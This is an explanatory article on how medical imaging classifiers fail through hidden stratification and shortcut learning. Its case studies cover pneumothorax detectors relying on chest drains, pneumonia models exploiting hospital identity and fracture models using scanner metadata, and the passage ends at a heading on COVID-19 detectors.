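# Hidden subgroups and shortcut learning in medical imaging AI: why classifiers fail confidently

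## How medical image classifiers are trained, scored and trusted

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns the probability that it shows a particular disease. Hospitals use classifiers to move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue and to screen large numbers of people, and some classifiers issue results that no human checks. Developers usually report a classifier's average performance on a set of test scans, and many classifiers now match specialists on this measure. But a classifier with a good average can still make frequent errors in one group of patients, sometimes the group in most danger.

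Many failures of this sort are caused by two problems that arise in training. In hidden stratification, a single disease label covers cases that look quite different from each other, and the classifier may do well on the common ones and badly on the rest. In shortcut learning, the classifier relies on something that accompanies the diagnosis without being a sign of it, such as a treatment device or a hospital's marker in the corner of the film.

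### Labels and training

Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights). Developers supply images, each labelled with the right answer, but don't specify what a condition such as a collapsed lung looks like. An optimisation procedure then changes the weights until the outputs mostly agree with the labels. The convolutional network, which builds large patterns from small patches of an image, long dominated work on chest radiographs. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, describe newer designs now used alongside it, including models trained on images together with the text of radiology reports.

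Few projects can pay radiologists to reread a hundred thousand scans, so the big public datasets take their labels from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. ChestX-ray14, which the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017, pairs 112,120 chest radiographs with fourteen disease labels that software extracted from report text by keyword. Stanford's CheXpert, with 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients, uses a more careful procedure, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues explain in *CheXpert* (2019). A program searches the summary section of each report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, so "cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain, although "exclude" alone would signal a negative. (A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space between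 the lung and the chest wall.) The program then combines the mentions, marking a finding positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and blank if the report never mentions it. Training uses only positive, negative and uncertain labels, so a blank is treated as a negative.

That last step can go wrong when a report on a follow-up scan leaves out a finding that everyone already knows about. The software then labels a diseased image as healthy, as Varoquaux and Cheplygina point out in *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022). According to *Who labels best*, a comparison of labelling methods for CT reports, many institutions still label reports by hand or with rules of this kind. Large language models are taking over some of the work. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest CT*, Yamagishi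 (2026) used one to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports and look for disagreements with the existing labels. Better reading of reports removes some errors, but it cannot supply a distinction that the list of labels lacks. CheXpert, for example, gives the same label to a sliver of air beside the lung and a complete collapse, and to a treated and an untreated case.

Training itself comes down to a penalty. For each image and each finding the network outputs a probability p, and the label y is 1 for disease or 0 for none. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is

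−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a diseased image, the penalty is 0.05 if the classifier gives a disease probability of 0.95, 0.51 if it gives 0.60, and 3.0 if it gives 0.05. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of images to reduce the total penalty over the whole training set. Because the penalties are totalled, a type of case that supplies 80% of the diseased images counts for far more than a type that supplies 20%. The penalty also doesn't depend on where in the image the evidence lies, so relying on a tube that reliably accompanies the disease can reduce it as effectively as relying on the disease itself.

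### Thresholds and what they measure

To turn a model's probability into a decision, someone must set a threshold above which the patient gets a further test, a treatment or priority in the queue. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that this threshold should be based on the medical consequences of each kind of error, not on a statistical optimum. Their running example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Setting a 10% threshold for extensive surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

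Most common measures describe a classifier's performance at one threshold. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 chest radiographs, 1,000 of which show a collapsed lung, and a classifier flags 880 of those 1,000 and 450 of the other 9,000.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all patients who have the disease | 1,000 of 10,000, or 10% |
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased patients whom the classifier flags | 880 of 1,000, or 88% |
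| Specificity | Share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged | 8,550 of 9,000, or 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 880 of 1,330, or 66% |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients' true diagnoses, which nobody knows when a scan arrives. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, which is closer to what a doctor wants to know, but it depends heavily on prevalence. If the same classifier is used in a clinic where 1% of patients have a collapsed lung, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 10,000 scans produce 88 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so its positive predictive value drops from 66% to 15%.

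The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. With an AUC of 0.90, a radiograph showing a collapsed lung scores higher than one without it in nine out of ten random pairings. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would not change its AUC, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

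### Probabilities as a measure of trust

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted 10% chance of a collapsed lung, about one in ten should have one. Calibration always refers to a particular population, so predictions can be calibrated overall but wrong for groups within it. Suppose 1,000 patients all receive a prediction of 10%, and 100 of them have a collapsed lung. If 200 of the patients came through the emergency department and account for 40 of the cases, the true rate is 20% among them and 7.5% among the other 800. Van Calster and colleagues use the term strong calibration for probabilities that are correct for every combination of patient characteristics, and they consider it unattainable in practice.

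A confidence score is a number attached to a single prediction that is meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. The simplest is softmax confidence, the probability the classifier gives to the class it predicts. It is named after the softmax function, which turns a network's raw outputs z₁, z₂, … into positive numbers that add up to one, using the rule pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If a retinal classifier gives "no diabetic eye disease" a probability of 92% and so predicts that class, its softmax confidence is 92%. With two classes and a threshold of 50%, softmax confidence is the larger of the two probabilities. The definition in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) implies that it can be the smaller one at other thresholds. For example, with a threshold of 10%, if the classifier gives a patient a 20% probability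 of cancer, it predicts "cancer" with a confidence of 20%.

Calibration and the ability to pick out errors are separate properties of a model's confidence scores. Bernhardt and colleagues show this with two hypothetical models that make identical predictions. The first gives each prediction a confidence equal to q, its true probability of being correct, and the second gives it a confidence of 0.9 + 0.1q. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second model has an average confidence of 95% but is right only half the time, so it is very poorly calibrated. Yet both models rank the cases in the same order, so a radiologist who checks the least confident predictions first will find the errors equally fast with either.

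In selective classification, a model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, which in a hospital means referring the case to a person. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats such a system as a pair of functions, a classifier f and a selector g, where g(x) is 1 if the system accepts image x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among them. An eye-screening program that answers on 7,500 of 10,000 photographs and sends 2,500 to an ophthalmologist has a coverage of 75%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk, but risk falls only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the trade-off between coverage and risk in one number.

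### New hospitals, new patients

All these figures describe a model's performance on a particular collection of scans. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives dissimilar patient groups and inconsistent image acquisition as typical sources. For example, a shift occurs when a retinal classifier was trained on images from one make of camera and a clinic buys another. Prevalence can also shift a lot. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports 36 malignant cases out of 78 in the test data from Duke University, 27 of 103 in data from Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD.

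External validation tests a model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, in order to catch such problems. An easier and more common practice is to set aside a random part of the original collection as a test set. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy problem to explain what this misses. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned position and ignored shape. A random test set could not have exposed this, since position predicts the answer there too.

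### How hidden stratification and shortcut learning overlap

Hidden stratification occurs when a labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently. A subgroup here is any set of cases that share a clinical, technical or demographic trait, whether or not anyone has labelled it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "lung cancer", a label that covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. A model may perform badly on a subgroup simply because the subgroup is rare, its labels are poor or its signs are faint. For example, a hairline hip fracture is harder to find than a displaced one, whatever else the image shows.

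A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. In chest radiographs, *RoentMod* lists markers that differ between hospitals or wards, traces of a patient's age, sex and size, and medical devices. Some of these associations reflect clinical practice, since doctors put drains into collapsed lungs. Others arise from how the dataset was assembled, for example when the diseased images come from one hospital and the healthy ones from another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a model's reliance on it. A network could in principle ignore the drain and use the edge of the lung, but often it does not, because training favours whichever feature is easier to pick up or less noisy. A drain is a bright tube, while the edge of a partly collapsed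 lung can be a very thin line.

Hidden stratification is a pattern of uneven performance, and shortcut learning is one possible cause of it. When a cue and a disease can each be present or absent, scans fall into four groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) create this situation deliberately in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* by adding an artefact, such as an artificial hospital tag, to diseased images with probability p and to healthy images with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.8, the tag appears on 80% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones. A model that relies on the tag will tend to miss disease in untagged images and raise false alarms in tagged healthy ones. Neither of these groups has its own label, so the shortcut has produced a hidden stratification. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes shortcut cues as a driver of many subgroup failures in practice,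 and adds that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the patient information available to developers.

### What an average can hide

The imaginary classifier above found 880 of 1,000 collapsed lungs. Suppose that 800 of those patients already had a chest drain, the tube that lets the trapped air out, and that the classifier found 95% of them, or 760. The other 200 had no drain, and it found 60% of them, or 120. Overall sensitivity is still 88%, but 80 of the 120 missed cases were in the fifth of patients without a drain. These patients most need an alarm because, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note, an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. Real pneumothorax classifiers have shown the same kind of gap.

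Average sensitivity can improve even while the model gets worse in the subgroup that matters most. If retraining raised sensitivity to 98% in patients with drains but cut it to 50% in patients without them, overall sensitivity would rise to 88.4%. If a hospital installed the original model in an emergency department where no patient had a drain yet, sensitivity there would be about 60%.

Abstention might still catch some of the 80 missed patients. Suppose the threshold for a collapsed lung is 0.5 and the hospital refers every prediction with a confidence below 80% to a radiologist. If the model gives a missed patient a probability of 0.45, it predicts "no collapse" with 55% confidence, and a radiologist reviews the scan. If it gives a probability of 0.02, its confidence in the same prediction is 98%, so no one reviews the scan. This second error is a silent failure, a wrong prediction made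 with too much confidence to be flagged. How much the referral rule protects patients therefore depends on whether the model's confidence falls when it is wrong on such a subgroup, which neither sensitivity nor AUC measures.

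## Pneumothorax classifiers and chest drains

Developers can measure a classifier's performance only on groups that somebody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the list of labels a schema. They argue that most medical schemas are incomplete, because they name a disease but leave out variants that look different or carry different risks. The longer version of their study, from 2020, gives four conditions that make a model likely to fail on an unlabelled subgroup:

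- The subgroup is rare, so it has little influence on training.
- Its labels contain more errors than those of other cases.
- Its visible signs are subtle.
- It lacks a feature that often accompanies the disease in other patients, such as a chest drain. The authors call such a feature a spurious correlate.

### Rare, subtle and badly labelled cases

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested the effects of rarity and label errors on CIFAR-100, which contains 60,000 everyday pictures in 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses. They trained a network on the broad classes alone. When they removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training set, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. When they gave a quarter of the mountain pictures wrong labels, accuracy on mountains fell from 90% to 73%, while accuracy on the broad class that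 contains them fell from 87% to 82%.

They then examined two sets of X-rays that a radiologist had labelled in finer detail. One came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, where an existing model detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. The other, MURA, contains X-rays of limbs originally labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The team trained a network on 13,942 MURA cases and tested it on another 714.

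| Subgroup | Share of its class | Result in the subgroup | Result in the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle hip fractures | 6% | Sensitivity 0.900 | Sensitivity 0.981 |
| Cervical hip fractures (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 13% | Sensitivity 0.911 | Sensitivity 0.981 |
| Severely displaced hip fractures | 36% | Sensitivity 0.996 | Sensitivity 0.981 |
| Degenerative joint disease in MURA | 43% | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.91 |
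| Metalwork in MURA | 11% | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.91 |

The hip model missed only about 12 of 643 fractures. About seven of the missed fractures were cervical and about four were subtle, though a fracture can be both. The AUCs for these subgroups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, but the researchers expected the differences in sensitivity to appear at a variety of thresholds. At a specificity of 50%, for example, sensitivity was 0.95 for subtle fractures, but 1.00 both for cervical fractures and overall.

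In MURA the worst results were for degenerative disease, the most common subgroup, so rarity can't be the explanation. The signs of degenerative disease are subtle, and only 60% of cases were originally labelled abnormal, compared with 92% of fractures. Metalwork is rare but shows up very brightly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the MURA gap matters much to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent, but they were far more worried by what they found in chest radiographs.

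### The chest radiograph audit

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a convolutional network that John Zech had trained on ChestX-ray14 to reproduce CheXNet, a well-known model. A radiologist reviewed the network's false alarms and missed cases, and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax images. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. At a specificity of 50%, it missed 1% of the cases with drains and 15% of those without.

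Like the hip and MURA tests, the audit measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether a confidence threshold would have sent the missed patients to a radiologist.

A chest drain means doctors have already found the collapsed lung and begun treating it, so an alarm is of little use. Without a drain, treatment may depend on how soon someone looks at the image, and Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018), in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, note that radiographs can wait in long worklists. At a university hospital in Munich, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, measured an average wait of an hour and a half for reports on radiographs showing a pneumothorax, though an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. The American College of Radiology recommends telling clinicians about a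 pneumothorax within minutes, according to *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features*.

The patients who would gain most from an automatic alarm are nearly all among those without a chest drain, although this group also includes patients whose doctors have diagnosed a pneumothorax and chosen just to observe it, as they sometimes do. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon point out that doctors make a special effort to look for rare, dangerous variants of a disease, whereas a model gives these variants no special weight unless its developers train it to account for the harm each error could cause. They suggest that regulators should require the makers of pneumothorax detectors to report performance on cases without chest drains.

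### What the cases are compared with

Each of these AUCs also depends on the controls, the radiographs without a pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not explain which controls they used for each subgroup. If they compared both subgroups with the same controls, the overall AUC should be the average of the two subgroup AUCs, weighted by the number of cases:

0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91

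The published figure is 0.87. The difference may arise because they also divided the controls by drain, in which case the overall AUC isn't a weighted average, or because the true share of cases with drains was below 80%. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, used later labels for the same collection, in which 63% of the test-set pneumothoraces have a drain. That share would give a weighted average of 0.88, close to the published figure.

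The choice of controls also affects the audit's positive predictive values, which were 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. Even if the network had been equally sensitive in both subgroups and the same false positives were counted in each, the two values would still differ. With four times as many cases with drains as without, a value of 0.90 for cases with drains would imply 0.69 for cases without. Part of the reported gap may therefore reflect subgroup size. The AUCs and sensitivities are better evidence that the network did worse without drains.

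Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, 2022) repeated the comparison with a clearer design. They trained networks on CheXpert images, half of them with a pneumothorax. Two data science students with no medical imaging experience labelled drains for the CheXpert test, and Oakden-Rayner supplied labels for a second test on ChestX-ray14. Each test used 300 pneumothorax images and 300 controls without drains.

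| Pneumothorax images in the test | AUC on CheXpert | AUC on ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with drains | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 150 with drains, 150 without | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 300 without drains | 0.77 | 0.66 |

These figures come from networks trained on 24,000 images. On CheXpert, the difference between drained and undrained cases was 10 percentage points with 4,000 training images and 8 with 24,000, so six times as much data narrowed it only slightly. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues measured only AUC, not how confident the networks were when they were wrong.

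### Drain or size?

Worse performance on pneumothoraces without drains does not prove that a network uses the drain. Untreated pneumothoraces may be harder to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists often miss small ones. A better test keeps the diseased cases the same and compares the network's performance using controls with and without drains. If the network relies on drains, it should do worse when the controls have them.

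Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, collected 6,434 radiographs of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of which showed a pneumothorax. They recorded the size of each pneumothorax and any thoracic tubes, then tested CheXNet and another algorithm trained on public data. CheXNet's AUC was 0.72 when the gap between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm and 0.82 when it was over 2 cm. But when the diseased patients had no tubes and the controls did, the algorithms could no longer tell the two groups apart. When only patients with a large pneumothorax had tubes, CheXNet's AUC rose to 0.875.

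On a ward where many patients have chest drains, such an algorithm could rank a patient with a drain and a re-expanded lung as high as one with an untreated collapse. This is the strongest evidence that the drain itself influences the scores, although it is also based only on AUC.

In their 2021 study, Rueckel and colleagues tried to weaken the effect by training on images in which people had outlined the edge of the collapsed lung. Several of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical scanners. In the test set, which came from the same Munich hospital, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax on one side had tubes, compared with 13% of the controls.

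An early prototype had outlines for about half of its pneumothorax training images. Its AUC was 0.77 for cases with tubes and 0.60 for cases without, and it still failed completely when only the controls had tubes. The final prototype had outlines for all of its pneumothorax training images, and its AUC was 0.89 for cases with tubes and 0.83 for cases without. For pneumothoraces larger than 1 cm, tubes in the diseased patients no longer made a significant difference. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because the final prototype had also trained on images from additional hospitals, including a small number from the Munich hospital. The researchers used the algorithms' uncalibrated scores only to calculate AUCs, so this study doesn't address confident errors either.

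Drains can also distort comparisons between men and women. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), a difference in pneumothorax performance between the sexes was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the number of drains. The study ranked subgroups by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. It penalizes confident errors most heavily, but averages them with all other errors.

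### Models trained on images and reports

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six newer models for the same weakness. These models learn to match medical images with text and need no extra training to make a diagnosis. The researchers measured how closely each radiograph matched one phrase naming pneumothorax and another meaning "no findings", then converted the two scores into a probability with the softmax function.

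Five of the six models performed better when the pneumothorax cases had drains. The difference ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted measure of precision and sensitivity, where random guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another dataset, so its result is weak evidence that it doesn't rely on drains.

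Sourget and colleagues examined the models' probabilities and found all six models poorly calibrated and overconfident. Three gave nearly every image a probability close to 50%. But the calibration curves pool all the images, so they do not show how confident the models were about the undrained cases they missed.

Pedersen and colleagues studied one of the six, MedCLIP, in more detail. Its image network processes a radiograph in 16 successive blocks. The researchers left the network unchanged and attached a simple classifier, called a probe, to the output of each block and another at the end. They trained these 17 probes to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14 to see how confidence developed from block to block. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for those without.

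That gap is much smaller than in the earlier studies, but it doesn't show that MedCLIP relies less on drains. Pedersen and colleagues sorted both the diseased cases and the controls by whether they had a drain. When every image in a comparison contains a drain, the drain can't help a model tell the diseased from the healthy, so the gap narrows even if the model relies on drains.

They measured confidence as the distance of each probability from 0.5. Average confidence stayed low until the thirteenth block, then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for pneumothorax cases but stayed below 0.25 for controls. Predictions were more confident for controls with drains than for controls without. The researchers interpret this as a sign of shortcut learning because, in an earlier experiment, small artificial marks also affected confidence in the later parts of a network. This evidence is suggestive at best,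 since confidence also rose for pneumothoraces without drains, and distance from 0.5 doesn't show whether a prediction leans towards disease or away from it.

The probabilities were overconfident in both subgroups and slightly worse calibrated in the one without drains. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring silent failures, but its averages combine correct and incorrect predictions. It does not report how confident the final probe was when it missed a pneumothorax without a drain.

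### Unreliable drain labels

Pedersen and colleagues also found that some of their drain labels were wrong. People without medical training had labelled drains by hand in the NEATX dataset, but only on images that showed a pneumothorax. For the controls, the team used labels from a network that Sourget and colleagues had trained on NEATX. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and, in three of them, saw a drain that the network had missed.

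Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the network's drain totals also look odd. It labelled 10,494 of the 22,931 controls in the test set (46%) as having drains. In Munich the share among controls was 13%, even though all those patients were lying down and many were seriously ill. The hospitals may differ, but the network may also have mistaken other tubes for drains.

Other researchers have also had to label drains automatically. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that was 97.1% accurate on NEATX test images. Its developers then applied it to the rest of ChestX-ray14 and to other datasets, and they warn that its labels may contain errors. NEATX has no controls, so testing on its images could not measure how well the detector works on controls. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), a detector for CheXpert had an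 AUC of 0.84 on just 60 test images, and the researchers kept only the radiographs with very high or very low drain scores.

These problems weaken the results for MedCLIP and the other image-text models, whose tests used automatic labels for the controls. They do not affect the main finding about older networks, because Oakden-Rayner, the students who labelled CheXpert and the Munich team all identified drains by eye.

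### A commercial model without the gap

One way to keep a model from using chest drains as a stand-in for pneumothorax is to train it to recognize drains as a separate finding. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) criticized earlier pneumothorax detectors for lacking a way to recognize them. Annalise.ai trained a commercial model, Annalise CXR, to identify 124 findings on chest radiographs, including drains.

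*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested this model on 2,557 existing X-ray studies from Australian clinics and a public American dataset. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled every study, with access to the patient's earlier and later scans and any CT reports. They distinguished a simple pneumothorax from a tension pneumothorax, in which the structures in the centre of the chest shift towards the opposite side. The model's AUC was 0.981 for simple cases and 0.997 for tension cases.

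The researchers then recalculated the AUC for four subgroups: patients without a drain, patients without fractures or removed ribs, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. They had decided in advance that a drop of more than 0.05 would be clinically important, and they ruled out a drop that large in every subgroup. Without drains, the AUC was 0.986 for simple cases and 0.998 for tension cases. The lowest AUC was 0.968, for simple cases in patients who were not upright.

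Annalise.ai funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. Luke Oakden-Rayner, who declared no financial interest, was also an author.

The result is good evidence that a pneumothorax detector can work when there is no drain. It is consistent with the CheXNet audit, because that network was trained on only 14 broad labels, none of them for drains. The longer list of labels may explain the difference, but Seah and colleagues did not test this by training a second model on the same images with fewer labels. They note that performance fell most with body position, the only subgroup trait missing from the training labels. They call this evidence circumstantial, and add that a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is not upright. The test images also came from the same population as the training images, so the study was not an external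 validation.

The subgroup figures are also limited evidence about drains, because the researchers excluded controls with drains as well as patients with them. This removed the comparison between untreated patients and controls with drains, on which the algorithms in Munich had failed. The full test set includes that comparison, with 65 undrained simple pneumothoraces and 179 drained controls. But these pairs make up only about 3% of those used to calculate the overall AUC, so even a serious failure on them would hardly change it.

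Annalise CXR gives each finding a confidence score, but the study used these scores only to calculate AUCs. An AUC of 0.986 among patients without drains would not change if the model scored them all lower than similar patients with drains. A hospital that used one threshold for everyone would then miss more pneumothoraces in patients without drains. To rule this out, researchers would need the model's sensitivity for these patients at the hospital's threshold. They would also need the scores of the missed cases to know whether a referral rule could have caught them.

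## Hospital and scanner marks in pneumonia, COVID-19 and fracture models

Radiographs carry traces of the hospital and the machine that produced them. Unlike a chest drain, many of these traces are too faint for people to notice. A classifier can use them to predict any disease that is more common at some hospitals than at others.

Suppose developers pool images from two hospitals. A third of the patients at the first have pneumonia, compared with one in a hundred at the second. The hospitals use different scanners, software and markers, so their images look slightly different. Early in training, a network can reduce its total penalty by giving every image from the first hospital a higher probability of pneumonia. This also improves its score on a random test set from the same pool, so the test would not reveal the flaw, just as it would not have for the network that sorted stars from moons.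 At a third hospital, the visual cues that set the first two apart are missing or no longer accompany the disease, and the network loses whatever it gained from them.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network run by Indiana University. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels may have widened the gap, because the Mount Sinai software counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned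 it only as a possibility.

A program can score well on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data by identifying the hospital, without examining the lungs. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 80% of those without. If a program scores images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai higher, an image with pneumonia will outrank one without it in 73% of random pairs, tie in 25% and rank lower in 2%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set.

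They then trained networks with the same design as CheXNet and tested them on new patients.

| Training images | AUC, NIH | AUC, Mount Sinai | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.93 on the pooled patients, but within either hospital it did no better than a network trained at that hospital alone. Its apparent advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals, where the hospital itself strongly predicts the diagnosis. Training on pooled data did not visibly hurt performance on the Indiana images, but the AUC there was below 0.93. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

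To isolate the effect of prevalence, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
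| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A bigger imbalance in pneumonia rates between the hospitals raised the AUC on pooled patients, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia. This is strong evidence that the networks exploited the hospital's identity. The decline in Indiana also suggests this, but it is less certain because the margins of error overlap.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital system was correct on 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark a patient's left or right side were especially informative. But cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

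The pneumonia networks' probabilities transferred worse than their rankings of patients. For a perfectly calibrated model, a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai network was tested on NIH patients, so a rise of 10 percentage points in predicted probability corresponded to a rise of only about half a percentage point in the actual rate of pneumonia. The slope was 10.4 when the NIH network was tested on Mount Sinai patients. Recalibrating a model on local patients can reduce such mismatches. Like the calibration curves for the image-text models, these slopes pool many patients, so they cannot reveal silent failures.

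### Scanners and routines inside one hospital

Building a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem. Zech and colleagues trained another network to distinguish portable radiographs taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% versus 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis.

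The researchers found the reason only when they looked through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners, and the emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. The researchers did not test whether the pneumonia network relied on these differences.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested neural networks using 23,602 hip radiographs. The networks could identify the scanner model from the image alone (AUC 1.00) and, less reliably, whether a doctor had marked the order as high priority (0.79). Their fracture classifier had an AUC of 0.78. A model that used only records of hospital routines, such as the scanner and the order's priority, reached 0.89, and adding the image did not improve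 that score.

The team then matched the fracture patients with controls who had similar records, since a model can't use the scanner or the priority of the order to tell patients apart if those details are the same. Matching by age and sex barely changed the AUC, which was 0.76. Matching on other patient traits as well, such as weight and recent falls, reduced it to 0.67. When the team also matched on hospital routines, the AUC fell to 0.52, no better than chance.

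In Badgeley and colleagues' 2018 preprint, the network's specificity fell from 77% with random controls to 37% with fully matched controls, at thresholds that caught about three-quarters of the fractures. The network was wrongly flagging patients who had no fracture but otherwise resembled fracture patients.

This result does not apply to every fracture detector. The classifier used image features that a network had learned from everyday photographs, and only 572 of its training images showed a fracture, which may explain why it learned so little about fractures. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the Adelaide model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found to miss subtle fractures. Its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching, though the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on.

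Hidden reliance on patient traits also makes a classifier's output harder to interpret. A radiologist who knows that a patient is old and has just fallen may add that knowledge to a score that already reflects it, counting the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss in ranking is small, but AUC does not measure whether the double counting made the combined probabilities overconfident.

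### COVID-19 detectors that learned the source

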